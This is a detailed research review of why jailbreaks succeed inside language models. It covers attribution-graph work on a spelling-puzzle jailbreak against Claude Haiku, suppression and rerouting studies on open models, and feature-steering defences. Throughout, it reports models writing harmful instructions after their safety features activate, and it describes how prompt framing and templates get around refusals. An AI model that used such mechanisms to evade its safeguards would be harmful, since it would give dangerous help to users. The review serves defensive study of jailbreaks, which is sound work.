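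The comparison is more informative than the immediate refusal alone, because ten times a feature's usual level is far outside its normal range, and a strong enough push on anything related to danger might cause a refusal. The researchers could choose the strength of the general features too, but those still failed. Strengthening the signal about the weapon was therefore not enough, which supports the idea that Haiku lacked the joined concept. The test is still rough, because it succeeded with one feature at an unnatural strength and doesn't show how active that feature would normally have to be to cause a refusal.

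### Finishing the sentence

Late recognition explains only part of the delay. By the end of the restatement, both of the "making the weapon" features that were active on the direct request had reached about 80 per cent of their level there. Haiku now represented the request in much the same way as when it refuses outright, but it usually carried on. Lindsey and colleagues followed the probabilities through the rest of the reply:

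| Point in the reply | Signs of a refusal |
|---|---|
| Just after the weapon's name | Almost none |
| After the restatement of the request | About a 5% chance of "I", followed by a refusal |
| After the first word of the instructions | About 30% of continuations avoid giving specifics |
| After the first specific detail | Very unlikely before the sentence or clause ends |
| At the start of a new sentence | Haiku says it can't provide details |

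The second and third rows measure different things, so they don't show that refusal became six times as likely within a word. For the fourth row, the researchers checked every plausible alternative word at each position by hand. Whichever word they chose, Haiku was very likely to continue with the instructions until it reached a full stop or a comma.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* attributes this to grammar and self-consistency. Once a sentence has started a list, more items are very likely to follow, and a refusal in the middle would break the syntax. This explanation is plausible, but the probabilities alone can't distinguish the effect of grammar from a tendency to stay on a topic once the model has begun it.

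Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, mainly attributes the reply to this conflict between coherence and safety. It says Haiku recognised the dangerous request "well before" it could change course. The technical paper supports a gap of less than a sentence, since the joined concept first appeared in Haiku's own restatement and the refusal came at the next sentence. Both causes are needed to explain the reply, because Haiku might have refused at once if it had joined the concepts earlier.

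In the attribution graph for "However", the first word of the new sentence, "harmful request" features activated by what Haiku has just written combine with sentence-start features to promote the word. A competing group of refusal features suppresses "However" and promotes "I", which would begin a direct refusal.

The "new sentence" features help make the refusal possible by changing where the model attends. The graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it shows only the features' effect on wording. When the researchers set these features to zero and froze the attention patterns, Haiku mostly stopped saying "However" and refused directly, consistent with the graph. When they set the same features to zero but let the attention patterns change, Haiku continued to comply.

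A test that changed only the prompt gave a consistent result. When the researchers had Haiku write without sentence breaks, the jailbreak became somewhat more effective. This test doesn't depend on the transcoder, so it is good evidence that sentence boundaries matter for this prompt, although it doesn't show the mechanism.

### A similar puzzle that Haiku refused

Haiku can also refuse without forming the joined concept. *Life of an unsuccessful jailbreak* (Chen and Lindsey, 2025), a short report of preliminary work at Anthropic, examines a failed version of the jailbreak in which the prompt gave the letters of the weapon's name separately instead of hiding them in a phrase. The researchers had expected Haiku to refuse this version more readily than the successful puzzle but less readily than the direct request. Instead, Haiku seemed to refuse it more readily than the direct request.

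In a familiar pattern, the letters activate features for the weapon, which activate "harmful request" features, which promote "I". But Chen and Lindsey found no features specifically for making the weapon, and the word "make" had little influence. This conflicts with the explanation that the successful jailbreak worked because Haiku had not connected the weapon with making it, since Haiku had not connected them here either but still refused.

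The graph did lead to a useful prediction. If "make" hardly matters, Haiku should still refuse when the user spells the weapon's name in separated letters and asks how to detect it. It did refuse, and wrongly implied that the user had asked how to create the weapon. With the initials puzzle, Haiku answered the same harmless question in full. It also answered the question in plain wording. One of the main weapon features was more active on the plain wording than on the separated letters, so that feature alone can't explain the refusal.

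Chen and Lindsey could not find out what activates the early "harmful request" features. When they traced back from these features, they mostly reached error nodes. They speculate that separated letters resemble jailbreaks that Haiku learned to refuse in training, but they found no feature for disguised text that would support this.

The mistaken refusal also shows that self-consistency can hold Haiku to a refusal, as well as to an answer, once it has written the first words. Having begun to refuse, Haiku had to name what it was refusing, and the graph suggests that it combined the weapon with the expectation of a harmful topic to produce "creating". When the researchers suppressed the features for a refusing assistant, Haiku continued with an accurate description of the user's question, although it doesn't normally refuse that topic. When they suppressed the features for naming the weapon,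 it continued with a different activity that it does refuse.

This second case weakens the account of the first but does not overturn it, because the intervention at ten times the usual level still shows that the joined concept can trigger a refusal. However, Haiku refused the separated letters through a mechanism that nobody has identified, and a full explanation of why the initials puzzle worked would also have to cover why the puzzle did not trigger that mechanism.

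There are further reasons not to generalise from the puzzle. Lindsey and colleagues expect different jailbreaks to use different mechanisms, and studies of open models have found other causes of success. This jailbreak is also fragile, since replacing one word in the phrase with another that has the same initial made Haiku very likely to refuse just after restating the request. The researchers also chose the case because their method worked on it, and the model dates from October 2024.

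The puzzle shows that a model can write a dangerous word before it represents the word's meaning, and that it can continue a harmful answer after its "harmful request" features become active. A developer who read only the transcript could reasonably have concluded that Haiku understood the request from the start and decided to help. This case can't show how many jailbreaks succeed because the model recognizes the harm late, or whether current models have the same weakness. A model that wrote out its reasoning first might connect the word to the request before answering, but the experiments on Haiku do not test this.

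### Tracing attention

Attention failed to join the weapon's name to the request, and it carried much of the effect of the new sentence. The graphs can't explain either of these important steps because they keep attention frozen. Even the intervention on the joined concept produced a refusal only when the researchers let attention change.

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a way to fill in part of what was missing. The match between a head's query and key vectors gives a score for each pair of positions. Because both vectors come from the residual stream, which SAEs can split into features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

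$$s(q,k) = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_i \sum_j a_i^{q}\, a_j^{k}\, \left(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions, $a$ is a feature's activation, $v$ is its direction, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of the head's weights. As a made-up example, if a weapon feature has activation 2 at the current position, a "request for instructions" feature has activation 3 earlier in the conversation, and the head's weight for the pair is 0.5, then the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. A researcher can rank all such pairs by the size of their contributions to find which ones led the head to attend to the earlier position.

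The second part of the method connects the heads to the attribution graph. For an edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* in the next layer, the part that passes through attention is

$$\sum_h a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \cdot \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

where $V_h$ and $O_h$ determine what head *h* copies and how it writes the result, and the last factor is how much the head attends from the target's position to the source's. Each term gives one head's share of the edge. If features were several layers apart, the number of possible routes through heads would grow exponentially, so Kamath and colleagues use SAE features at every layer. The price is that connections through the MLPs are no longer linear, as they were with transcoders, and may be harder to interpret or hold only for the prompt in question.

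The researchers tested the method on simple prompts where the old graphs had been unhelpful. One prompt mentions an Aunt Sally, and Haiku later completes "Aunt" with "Sally". The old graph showed only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". The new analysis found heads that attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the key side of these heads, Haiku predicted other common names for aunts. They had to change many heads to do this, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the remaining heads. They suspect that other heads normally make up for the loss, much like the backup features in the open models.

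Asking Haiku whether bananas are yellow is more like the jailbreak problem, because Haiku has to relate two items at different positions. Kamath and colleagues found one set of heads that attends from the colour to the banana when the two match, and another that does so when they don't. Strengthening "red" and weakening "yellow" on the query side of these heads changed Haiku's answer from "Yes" to "No". The earlier graphs could not have revealed this mechanism, because the important difference was which heads carried the information.

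None of the published examples is the spelling puzzle, so the failure to join the word and the request remains a hypothesis. Kamath and colleagues list entity binding, or how a model tracks which items belong together, as a subject for future work. The later finding that Haiku fails multiple-choice questions after a harmful statement concerns a different mechanism, though it shows that query and key features can help explain safety-related behaviour.

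The method also explains a head's scores more fully than its attention, because the attention a position receives depends on the scores of the other positions too. With the usual exponential weighting, a position with a score of 3 receives 88 per cent of a head's attention if the only other position has a score of 1. If a third position has a score of 5, that share falls to 12 per cent. In the jailbreak, the request might have lost attention because its own score was low or because another part of the prompt scored higher. The method provides the scores for all positions, but researchers still have to search by hand for the effects that matter. Error nodes also remain a problem, and in a multiple-choice example they hid much of how Haiku worked out which answer was correct.

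Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents work by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, which adds sparse attention features to the graphs for Qwen3-1.7B and lists the feature pairs that explain why each attention feature attends where it does. Researchers can use these graphs to look for a similar failure in a model that anyone can download.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes the model itself, training a version of GPT-2 to use sparse attention. The paper reports that the retrained model needed 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90 per cent of the attention-related influence in its graphs. These simpler graphs describe only the retrained model, so they can't explain why a jailbreak worked on an existing chat model such as Haiku.

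*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* may be the most relevant development for the spelling puzzle. It looks for small sets of directions in which queries and keys match, and in large language models it finds them for both binding and categories of meaning. To apply this to the puzzle, researchers would need to compare the same attention heads on the direct request and on the jailbreak, then restore the missing match and see whether Haiku refuses as soon as it has written the word.

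## Comparing successful and failed jailbreaks in open models

The spelling puzzle worked on Haiku partly because the model recognised the harm too late, but that explains only one prompt. With open models, researchers can run thousands of prompts and look for what usually differs inside a model when a jailbreak works. They have proposed three main explanations. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, argue that jailbreaks suppress features that refusal depends on. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, think that jailbreaks reroute the computation, so safety features stay active but lose their influence. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model can still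 represent a request as harmful while it complies.

| Study | Models | Prompts | Tool | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swain and Dutta | Five Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters | 86,157 per model, plus rewrites of 100 harmful requests per chat model | Transcoders | Silence features, amplify their suppressors, restore features |
| Wagle and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat | 30 pairs, 4 of them with a successful jailbreak | Transcoders and attribution graphs | Remove three newly active features |
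| Zhao and colleagues | Chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B | 100 harmful and 100 harmless to set the averages, plus three types of jailbreak | Average activations at two token positions | Steer along two directions |

### Suppression

Attribution graphs leave out inactive features, which make up about 99 per cent of a transcoder's features on any given prompt. Swain and Dutta point out that a feature can be inactive either because the prompt contains nothing it responds to, or because other active features push it below its threshold even though the prompt contains something relevant. For example, a feature for requests to deceive people would be inactive on a recipe because nothing in a recipe activates it. It might also be inactive on a request for a deceptive message in a short story, because features for fiction suppress it. The two cases look the same in the graph,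 but only suppression could help explain a jailbreak.

To find features of the second kind, Swain and Dutta developed a score called counterfactual activation potential (CAP). It has three parts, two of which come from the model's activations and weights:

$$\alpha_f(P) = e_f \cdot \bar{r}(P), \qquad \gamma_f(P) = \sum_{s} |w_{s \to f}|\; \bar{a}_s(P)$$

The first, α, measures how strongly prompt *P* drives feature *f*. It is the product of the feature's encoder vector *e* and the residual stream, averaged over the prompt's positions. The second, γ, measures how strongly other features suppress *f*. It sums the negative connections *w* to *f* from other active features, the suppressors *s*, weighting each connection by the suppressor's average activation. Researchers can calculate both even when *f* is inactive.

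The third part, safety criticality (SC), requires an intervention. The researchers set the feature to zero on harmful prompts that the model refuses and record the share on which it then complies. They average α and γ over refused prompts and convert each average to a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the mean for the features under study. The score is the product

$$\text{CAP}(f) = z_\alpha(f) \cdot z_\gamma(f) \cdot \text{SC}(f)$$

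For example, one feature in Qwen3-8B was 1.42 standard deviations above the mean for drive and 1.20 above the mean for suppression, and silencing the feature stopped 49.9 per cent of the refusals tested. Its CAP is 1.42 × 1.20 × 0.499 = 0.85.

The product is supposed to be high only when all three parts are high, but two negative numbers also multiply to a positive one. One feature in the chat version of Gemma 3 4B was about 0.7 standard deviations below the mean on both measures and still scored 0.35. This was the highest score among the ten features the researchers followed through jailbreaks in that model. The model's four top-scoring features were not among the ten.

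Silencing every feature in turn would take too long, so Swain and Dutta first selected 50 candidates per model that were more active on refused prompts than on harmless ones. Each candidate had to be active on at least ten refused prompts. The method can therefore find a safety feature that a jailbreak silences, but it would miss one that other features always suppress.

Silencing a candidate feature turned at least one refusal into compliance for 78 to 100 per cent of candidates, depending on the model. That is a low threshold, since features were tested on as many as 100 prompts, but some effects were large. Silencing a single feature in Gemma 3 4B stopped 82.5 per cent of refusals. This is surprising because Prakash and colleagues removed whole sets of features from Gemma 2 2B and got harmful answers on only a third of prompts. The difference may be partly because Swain and Dutta tested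 each feature only on prompts where it was active.

The researchers then compared refusals with successful jailbreaks of the same requests. An automated attack used a second language model to reframe each refused request, for example as fiction or technical documentation, until the target model complied. In the successful jailbreaks, 19 of the 30 features they followed across three chat models were suppressed more strongly and became less active. The clearest case was a feature in Qwen3-1.7B, where suppression quadrupled and activation fell from 59.6 to 11.9.

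In the base version of Gemma 2 2B, however, only three of the ten features tested became less active on the prompt, although suppression rose for all ten, by a factor of 3.2 to 6.6. Swain and Dutta suggest that some of the other seven are active mainly while the model writes its reply, and that the rest respond to longer and more elaborate prompts. γ may also tend to rise whenever a rewrite makes a prompt more elaborate, whether or not the feature becomes less active.

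The measurements have two further problems. Activations are averaged over all positions in the prompt, so a longer prompt can lower a feature's average even if the feature responds just as strongly to the same words. Also, γ counts only negative inputs, while a feature's activation depends on the sum of all its inputs, so a feature could become less active because its positive inputs weakened. The drive term doesn't distinguish weaker positive inputs from stronger suppression, because it uses the residual stream after the suppressors have written to it.

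In a more direct test, the researchers took prompts that the model refused, left them unchanged and amplified a feature's suppressors. At the strongest setting, the target features lost 42 per cent of their activation on average, and 29 per cent of refusals turned into compliance. Amplifying random active features from the same layers lowered activation by 6 per cent and stopped 5 per cent of refusals. This is the best evidence for suppression, but it doesn't show that silencing the target feature stopped the refusals, because its suppressors also affect other features. Researchers could check this by amplifying the suppressors while holding the target feature at its normal level.

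If a jailbreak worked by suppressing one essential feature, restoring that feature should bring the refusal back. Swain and Dutta tried this on 182 jailbroken prompts in Gemma 2 2B, and refusal returned in 27. The test is less informative than it seems, because seven of the ten features hadn't lost activation on the prompt. But restoring the three that had brought refusal back in only 10 to 25 per cent of cases, so the jailbreaks must usually have changed something else as well.

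It is also unclear how some of these features support refusal. In Qwen3-8B, the features with the highest CAP write in a direction away from refusal and towards the activations typical of successful jailbreaks, yet silencing them makes the model refuse less. Swain and Dutta therefore argue against selecting features by their similarity to the refusal direction. The result could equally mean that the features affect refusal through an indirect route that nobody has traced.

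### Rerouting

Wagle and colleagues built attribution graphs for 30 pairs of prompts in Llama-2-7B-chat, each consisting of a harmless request and an attempted jailbreak. They took the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph and measured how much the strength *A* of each path *p* changed in the other graph:

$$R(p) = \frac{|A(p;\ \text{jailbreak}) - A(p;\ \text{harmless})|}{A(p;\ \text{harmless})}$$

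A path whose strength falls from 0.5 to 0.1 has a score of 0.8. The pair's rerouting score is the average over the 20 paths.

Only four of the 30 jailbreaks succeeded. The rerouting score correlated with success (r = 0.46, p = 0.01), but three other measures, including a count of suppressed features, did not correlate significantly. Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks bypass the safety features, which remain active but no longer affect the output.

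With four successes, the correlation depends heavily on each one. If the jailbreak with the highest rerouting score had failed, the correlation would have been about 0.32, by a rough calculation from the published values, and no longer significant. The pattern looks stronger among attacks that move from a harmless topic to a harmful one. All four successes were among the 11 prompts of this type, and they had the four highest scores in that group. If the scores had nothing to do with success, the chance of this would be 1 in 330. However, Wagle and colleagues added one of the four to the group by hand, after keyword-based sorting had put it elsewhere. Their result is a reason to test rerouting on many more attacks of this type, but it can't establish how jailbreaks work in general.

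In a larger test on 500 more pairs, 42 jailbreaks succeeded, but the rerouting score was exactly zero for every pair. The two prompts in each pair were about unrelated topics, so their graphs had almost no paths in common to compare. The measure therefore works only when the harmless prompt closely resembles the jailbreak.

Comparing a jailbreak with a harmless request about cooking causes a more basic problem. Refusal features would not normally be active on the harmless request, so the comparison can't show whether the jailbreak suppressed them. The count of suppressed features includes only features that were active on the harmless prompt, and most of those are probably unrelated to safety. The lack of a correlation is therefore no evidence against suppression, and the claim that safety features stay active has no direct support. Testing that claim would require comparing each successful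 jailbreak with a refused version of the same request, as Swain and Dutta did.

The graphs also cover only early layers, whereas most of Swain and Dutta's candidates were in the last layers of their models. When Wagle and colleagues left out the error nodes, the replacement model's predictions barely resembled the original's. They present this as proof that error nodes are necessary, but it also means that the features alone reproduce very little of the model's behavior. A path between features may therefore explain little about how the model reached its answer.

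As a causal test, the researchers took each of the four successful jailbreaks and removed the three features that had gained the most activation compared with the harmless prompt. This didn't restore refusal in any of them. According to the paper's abstract, however, targeted interventions improve robustness. Wagle and colleagues suggest that the effect is spread over many features that can replace each other, much like the backup features in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. But one of the four jailbreaks had only three newly active features, and the researchers had removed all of them. In that case at least, the cause must be something that the graph didn't cover or the method didn't select.

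Another result in the paper fits the third explanation better. Wagle and colleagues plotted the model's activations for 150 prompts of each type. In an early layer, successful jailbreaks lay between harmful and harmless requests, but by layer 15 they were among the harmful ones. A two-dimensional plot is weak evidence, but it suggests that the model represented these requests as harmful and answered them anyway.

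### Separation

Zhao and colleagues looked for harm and refusal at different places in the prompt. The first is the last token of the user's instruction. The second is the last template token before the reply, where earlier work had usually looked for the refusal direction. Their harm score compares the activations *h* at the first position with the averages μ for harmful and harmless instructions at each of the model's *L* layers:

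$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left[ \cos(h^{\ell}, \mu^{\ell}_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h^{\ell}, \mu^{\ell}_{\text{harmless}}) \right]$$

A positive score means the request looks more like a harmful one. The refusal score works the same way at the second position, but uses averages for refused and accepted instructions.

The model's mistakes are the informative cases. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model accepted still resembled other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused resembled other harmless ones. At the last template token, the accepted harmful requests instead resembled harmless ones, and the refused harmless requests resembled harmful ones. Many of the refused harmless requests contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill the lights in a room. The model represented these requests as harmless,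 so the harm score doesn't simply detect alarming words.

Each position gives a steering direction, and in Llama 3 8B steering along either one could make the model refuse nearly all harmless requests. To tell the directions apart, Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Steering along the harm direction changed the answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

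This is good evidence that the harm direction affects the model's judgement of a request. The refusal direction may do little more than promote negative replies, which would explain its result here and fit Kazei's finding about refusal-like openings.

The researchers then applied the harm score to jailbreaks that had worked. They tested three types: suffixes that an algorithm optimises, ready-made templates that surround a request, and persuasive rewording. The following figures come from a test of the score as a jailbreak detector. They show how often it remained positive, meaning that the model still represented the request as harmful:

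| Model | Optimised suffix | Template | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 100.0% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

The separation explanation fits the suffix attacks well in all three models. It fits persuasion less well, because persuasion led Llama 2 to represent most of the harmful requests as harmless. With templates, the harm score stayed positive in every successful case in the Llama models, but in only about half in Qwen2. The explanation therefore depends on the model as well as the type of attack.

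A positive score means only that a request is closer to the harmful average than to the harmless one. The score could still be much lower than for a direct request, perhaps too low to trigger a refusal. Zhao and colleagues also didn't strengthen the harm signal during a jailbreak to see whether the refusal returned. Their evidence about jailbreaks is therefore correlational, although their causal tests establish what the two directions do in ordinary requests.

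Suppression and separation can both occur in the same jailbreak, which could leave the representation of harm intact but suppress the features in later layers that turn it into a refusal. Something similar happened in Haiku, which still wrote about the danger of mixing bleach and ammonia after researchers suppressed its "harmful request" features. To show that this happens in jailbreaks, a study would need to measure both the harm score and the suppressed features on the same jailbreaks.

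### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Each of these explanations is global, meaning that it proposes a single mechanism for many jailbreaks. An older one is that jailbreaks work by making a request look less harmful to the model. Much of the evidence for it comes from the last template token, where successful jailbreaks resemble harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues point out that the two may look alike there only because the model is about to answer both.

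Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, doubt that a single mechanism explains every successful jailbreak. Their method, LOCA, looks for a local explanation, meaning the smallest set of internal changes that makes one particular jailbreak fail. It starts with a request that the model refuses and a jailbreak of the same request that succeeds. It then copies parts of the activations from the refused prompt into the jailbreak prompt, one token and one SAE direction at a time, until the model starts its reply as it did when it refused.

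There are far too many possible changes to try them all, so LOCA estimates the effect of each. For token *i* and SAE direction *v*, the estimate is

$$d(i, v) = \left[ \nabla_{h_i} \text{KL}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, p_{\text{jail}})^{\top} v \right] \left[ (h_i^{\text{ref}} - h_i^{\text{jail}})^{\top} v \right]$$

KL measures how much the model's predictions for the first word of its reply differ between the refused prompt and the jailbreak. The first bracket is how quickly KL changes as the activation moves along *v*, and the second is how far the activation would move. If KL falls by 0.4 per unit and the activation would move by 1.5 units, the estimated change in KL is −0.6. LOCA makes the move with the most negative estimate, recalculates the estimates for the others, and repeats this up to 20 times. Because the prompts have different lengths, LOCA stretches or shortens the refused instruction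 so that each jailbreak token has a corresponding token.

Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA on jailbreaks from a collection of 10,800 attacks produced by 35 methods. In Llama 3.1 8B, six to eight changes in early layers were enough, on average, to restore the opening of a refusal. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B needed about 12 changes, the chat version of Gemma 3 27B about 9, and Qwen3-8B about 10, though in the last two models this worked reliably only in later layers. Two earlier methods often failed even after 20 changes. The sample sizes are unclear, since the main text describes 225 eligible pairs for Llama and a sample of 140 for Gemma 3, while a figure caption gives 50 jailbreaks.

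These results help explain why restoring a single feature rarely worked for Swain and Dutta. Several changes are usually necessary, and they have to be at the right tokens. LOCA performed much worse when Kumar and Ahuja averaged the effects over tokens, as the earlier methods do.

One jailbreak of Llama seems to have combined two mechanisms, suppressing a sign of harm and making the request look like ordinary programming. The attack used a template that claims to put the model in a special operating mode. Two changes in a middle layer were enough to bring back the opening of a refusal. One strengthened a feature for harmful requests on the chat-template token that introduces the assistant's reply, and the other weakened a feature for harmless requests to write code on a punctuation mark in the prompt.

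The same jailbreak was harder to explain in an early layer, where LOCA needed five changes. The last change strengthened a feature for harmless questions, which should make a refusal less likely. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misunderstood that feature. They also found Llama's features easier to interpret than Gemma 2's, which they attribute to the chat data in the training set of Llama's SAE.

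A change that restores a refusal does not necessarily reverse what caused the jailbreak. In middle layers, LOCA relied increasingly on template tokens, and Zhao and colleagues found that refusal is represented at the last of these tokens. Copying activations there from a refused prompt may just copy the decision to refuse, which would stop a jailbreak regardless of how it worked. Changes to early-layer activations at the user's words are more informative, but the researchers found these hardest to interpret.

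LOCA also worked about as well when Kumar and Ahuja paired the tokens of the two instructions at random. They suggest that most tokens in a refused request carry a similar safety signal. If so, the method may often add a general signal from the refused prompt rather than correct something specific to the jailbreak. The measure of success depends on the first word of the reply, which makes it unreliable for jailbreaks that make a model apologise before it complies. On a smaller set of Llama replies, a separate classifier confirmed that LOCA prevented harmful answers more often than the other methods did.

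Das, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features*, also looked for explanations within individual prompts. In each of 265 harmful prompts from 14 categories, they identified the words most closely related to harmful concepts and the SAE features in Gemma 2 2B that were most active on those words. Strengthening small groups of these features could make the model's replies more harmful. Choosing features based on one word worked about as well as using all the relevant words. The features differed between prompts, but strengthening them had the most effect in the middle and late layers across many types of harm.

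This suggests a compromise in which jailbreaks share a general location in the model but depend on different features. The evidence is limited because Das and colleagues did not compare successful with failed jailbreaks. They counted any increase in a judge's harmfulness score as a sign of vulnerability, and some increases will occur by chance. They also strengthened the same features on harmless rewrites of the prompts, and took the smaller effect as evidence that the features were specific to each prompt. But a harmless prompt would probably get a safer reply anyway.

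No single explanation of why jailbreaks succeed has yet worked across models and types of attack. The most widely supported claim is that the refusal signal at the end of the prompt weakens when a jailbreak works, but this is close to restating that the model didn't refuse. The reason it weakens seems to vary by attack. Optimised suffixes usually leave the model's representation of harm intact, persuasion often changes it, and some reframed requests appear to suppress features that refusal depends on.

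## Using features to detect and block jailbreaks

Features could help stop jailbreaks even if nobody can say exactly why each jailbreak works. A developer could use them to detect harmful requests and block them, or to change a model's activations so that the model refuses more reliably. Simpler methods already exist for both tasks, so features are worth using only if they work better.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that features can improve steering. Google DeepMind had found a year earlier that features were worse than a simple classifier at detecting harmful requests.

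### Choosing and steering the features

The method of Assogba and colleagues, Context-Conditioned Delta Steering (CC-Delta), starts from pairs of prompts. One prompt is a harmful request on its own, and the other contains the same request, word for word, inside a jailbreak template. For each pair *i* and SAE feature *f*, the researchers average the feature's activation over the *T* tokens of the request in each prompt and take the difference:

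$$\delta_f^{(i)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} z_{f,t}^{(i)} - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \tilde{z}_{f,t}^{(i)}$$

Here *z* is a feature's activation on the plain request, and $\tilde{z}$ is its activation on the same words inside the jailbreak template. If a feature averages 4 on the plain request and 1 on those words inside the template, the difference is 3. The comparison leaves out the template's own words, though these can still affect the activations on the request.

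The researchers then discard features that change in more than 95 per cent of pairs, because such a change probably reflects the templates' formatting. For the rest, a statistical test checks whether the feature shifts consistently in one direction, with a correction for testing tens of thousands of features at once. The features that pass are ranked by

$$R_f = \frac{|\text{median}(\delta_f)|}{\text{std}(\delta_f) + \epsilon}$$

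where ε is a small constant. A feature that shifts by a similar amount in every pair therefore ranks above one with a larger but erratic shift. The method ignores the features' labels and doesn't require the model to generate any harmful replies.

While the model runs, CC-Delta adds each selected feature's average difference Δ back to its activation, multiplied by a strength α. An SAE's decoder only adds up feature directions, so this amounts to adding one fixed vector to the residual stream:

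$$h' = h + \alpha \sum_{f \in S} \Delta_f\, w_f$$

where *S* is the set of selected features and *w* is a feature's direction. Once the researchers have found this vector, they no longer need the SAE. Running the SAE at every token made the steering step 13 to 29 times slower than adding the vector directly.

The closest alternative, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), also adds one vector at the same layer. It uses the average difference between the raw activations on plain and jailbroken prompts, which includes everything that differs between them. If the activations differ by 1 unit along a direction that affects refusal and by 3 units along a direction for the template's style, CAA shifts them three times as far along the style direction as along the refusal direction. If the SAE has separate features for the two, CC-Delta can add only the refusal feature.

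### Results on four chat models

Assogba and colleagues used 808 harmful requests, half to choose features and half for testing. They applied twelve types of jailbreak. Six put the request inside a template, and the other six rewrite it. They chose the features using only five of the templates, so the test included seven types that had not been used to choose features.

Two automatic graders scored how harmful the replies were, and the safety score is 100 minus the average of their scores. The researchers also measured the model's general knowledge, its ability to follow instructions, and the fluency of its replies to plain harmful requests. The table shows the highest safety score that each steering method reached without lowering any of these three measures by more than 10 points. The other two defences have no setting to adjust. One is a reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly, and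 the other is OpenAI's moderation service, which screens prompts before they reach the model.

| Model | No defence | CAA | CC-Delta | Reminder | Moderation of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 60.1 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 77.3 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 | 57.3 | 70.4 | 64.1 | 78.9 |

CC-Delta beat CAA on all four models, though only by 0.4 points on Gemma 2 9B, where CAA did better on the familiar attacks. On the unfamiliar attacks, CC-Delta offered a better trade-off between safety and usefulness on every model. Its main drawback was that instruction-following scores fell by about 7 to 9 points, while general knowledge scores fell by less than 3. O'Brien and colleagues saw a much larger loss of knowledge when they strengthened a single refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini. Assogba and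 colleagues suggest that earlier attempts steered too few features, since their own method often needed tens or hundreds.

CC-Delta's advantage over CAA may come partly from finer control. Researchers can adjust both the number of features and the steering strength in CC-Delta, but only the strength in CAA. On Llama, increasing CAA's strength took it abruptly from almost no effect to serious damage, so it had no useful setting within the 10-point limit.

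The result is less impressive next to the simpler defences. The reminder barely reduced usefulness, beat CC-Delta on Llama, and was only 3 to 7 points behind on the other models. Moderation scored higher than CC-Delta on all four models, but the comparison somewhat favours moderation because the researchers assumed it doesn't reduce usefulness, ignoring any harmless prompts it would block.

At its strongest settings, CC-Delta reached a safety score of about 99 on every model, but fluency fell to zero on Llama and Gemma 2 9B. A model that writes gibberish gives no harmful answers, so a high safety score alone doesn't show that it has learned to refuse.

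To find out what made CC-Delta work, the researchers removed parts of it on Llama. The trade-off got worse when they compared whole prompts instead of matching words, and also when they ranked features by the size of their shift without the statistical test. Making both changes destroyed the model's usefulness. With word matching, CAA failed to improve safety at all. The gain therefore seems to come from combining SAE features with a careful way of choosing them.

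It is less clear what the chosen features represent. On Llama, the 25 highest-ranked features were all less active inside the jailbreak, and 19 were completely inactive. This fits Swain and Dutta's account, in which jailbreaks suppress features that refusal depends on. But while the top feature's label concerns freedom of speech, other labels concern musicians, drinks and Java code. Nine of the top ten features also had nearly the same average activation on the plain requests, which would be odd if they responded to such different subjects.

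One possible reason is position. The request comes near the start of a plain prompt but often much later in a template, so some of the chosen features may respond to position rather than harm. Putting harmless requests in the same templates would help separate the two.

### Other comparisons of steering methods

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, found that the choice of baseline can reverse the result of a comparison between steering SAE features and steering raw activations. Most of their experiments weaken refusal rather than strengthen it. In Gemma 2 9B, changing SAE features at one layer appeared more efficient than steering raw activations across all layers, but raw-activation steering was more efficient when limited to the same layer. Assogba and colleagues avoided this problem by applying CAA at the same layer as CC-Delta.

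However, Luo and colleagues also report that raw-activation steering preserves a model's abilities better when the aim is to add refusals, which seems to contradict the results for CC-Delta. This is probably because they chose features by similarity to the refusal direction, an approach that Swain and Dutta had argued against. Luo and colleagues didn't test CC-Delta's way of choosing features, so CC-Delta's advantage over CAA still lacks an independent check.

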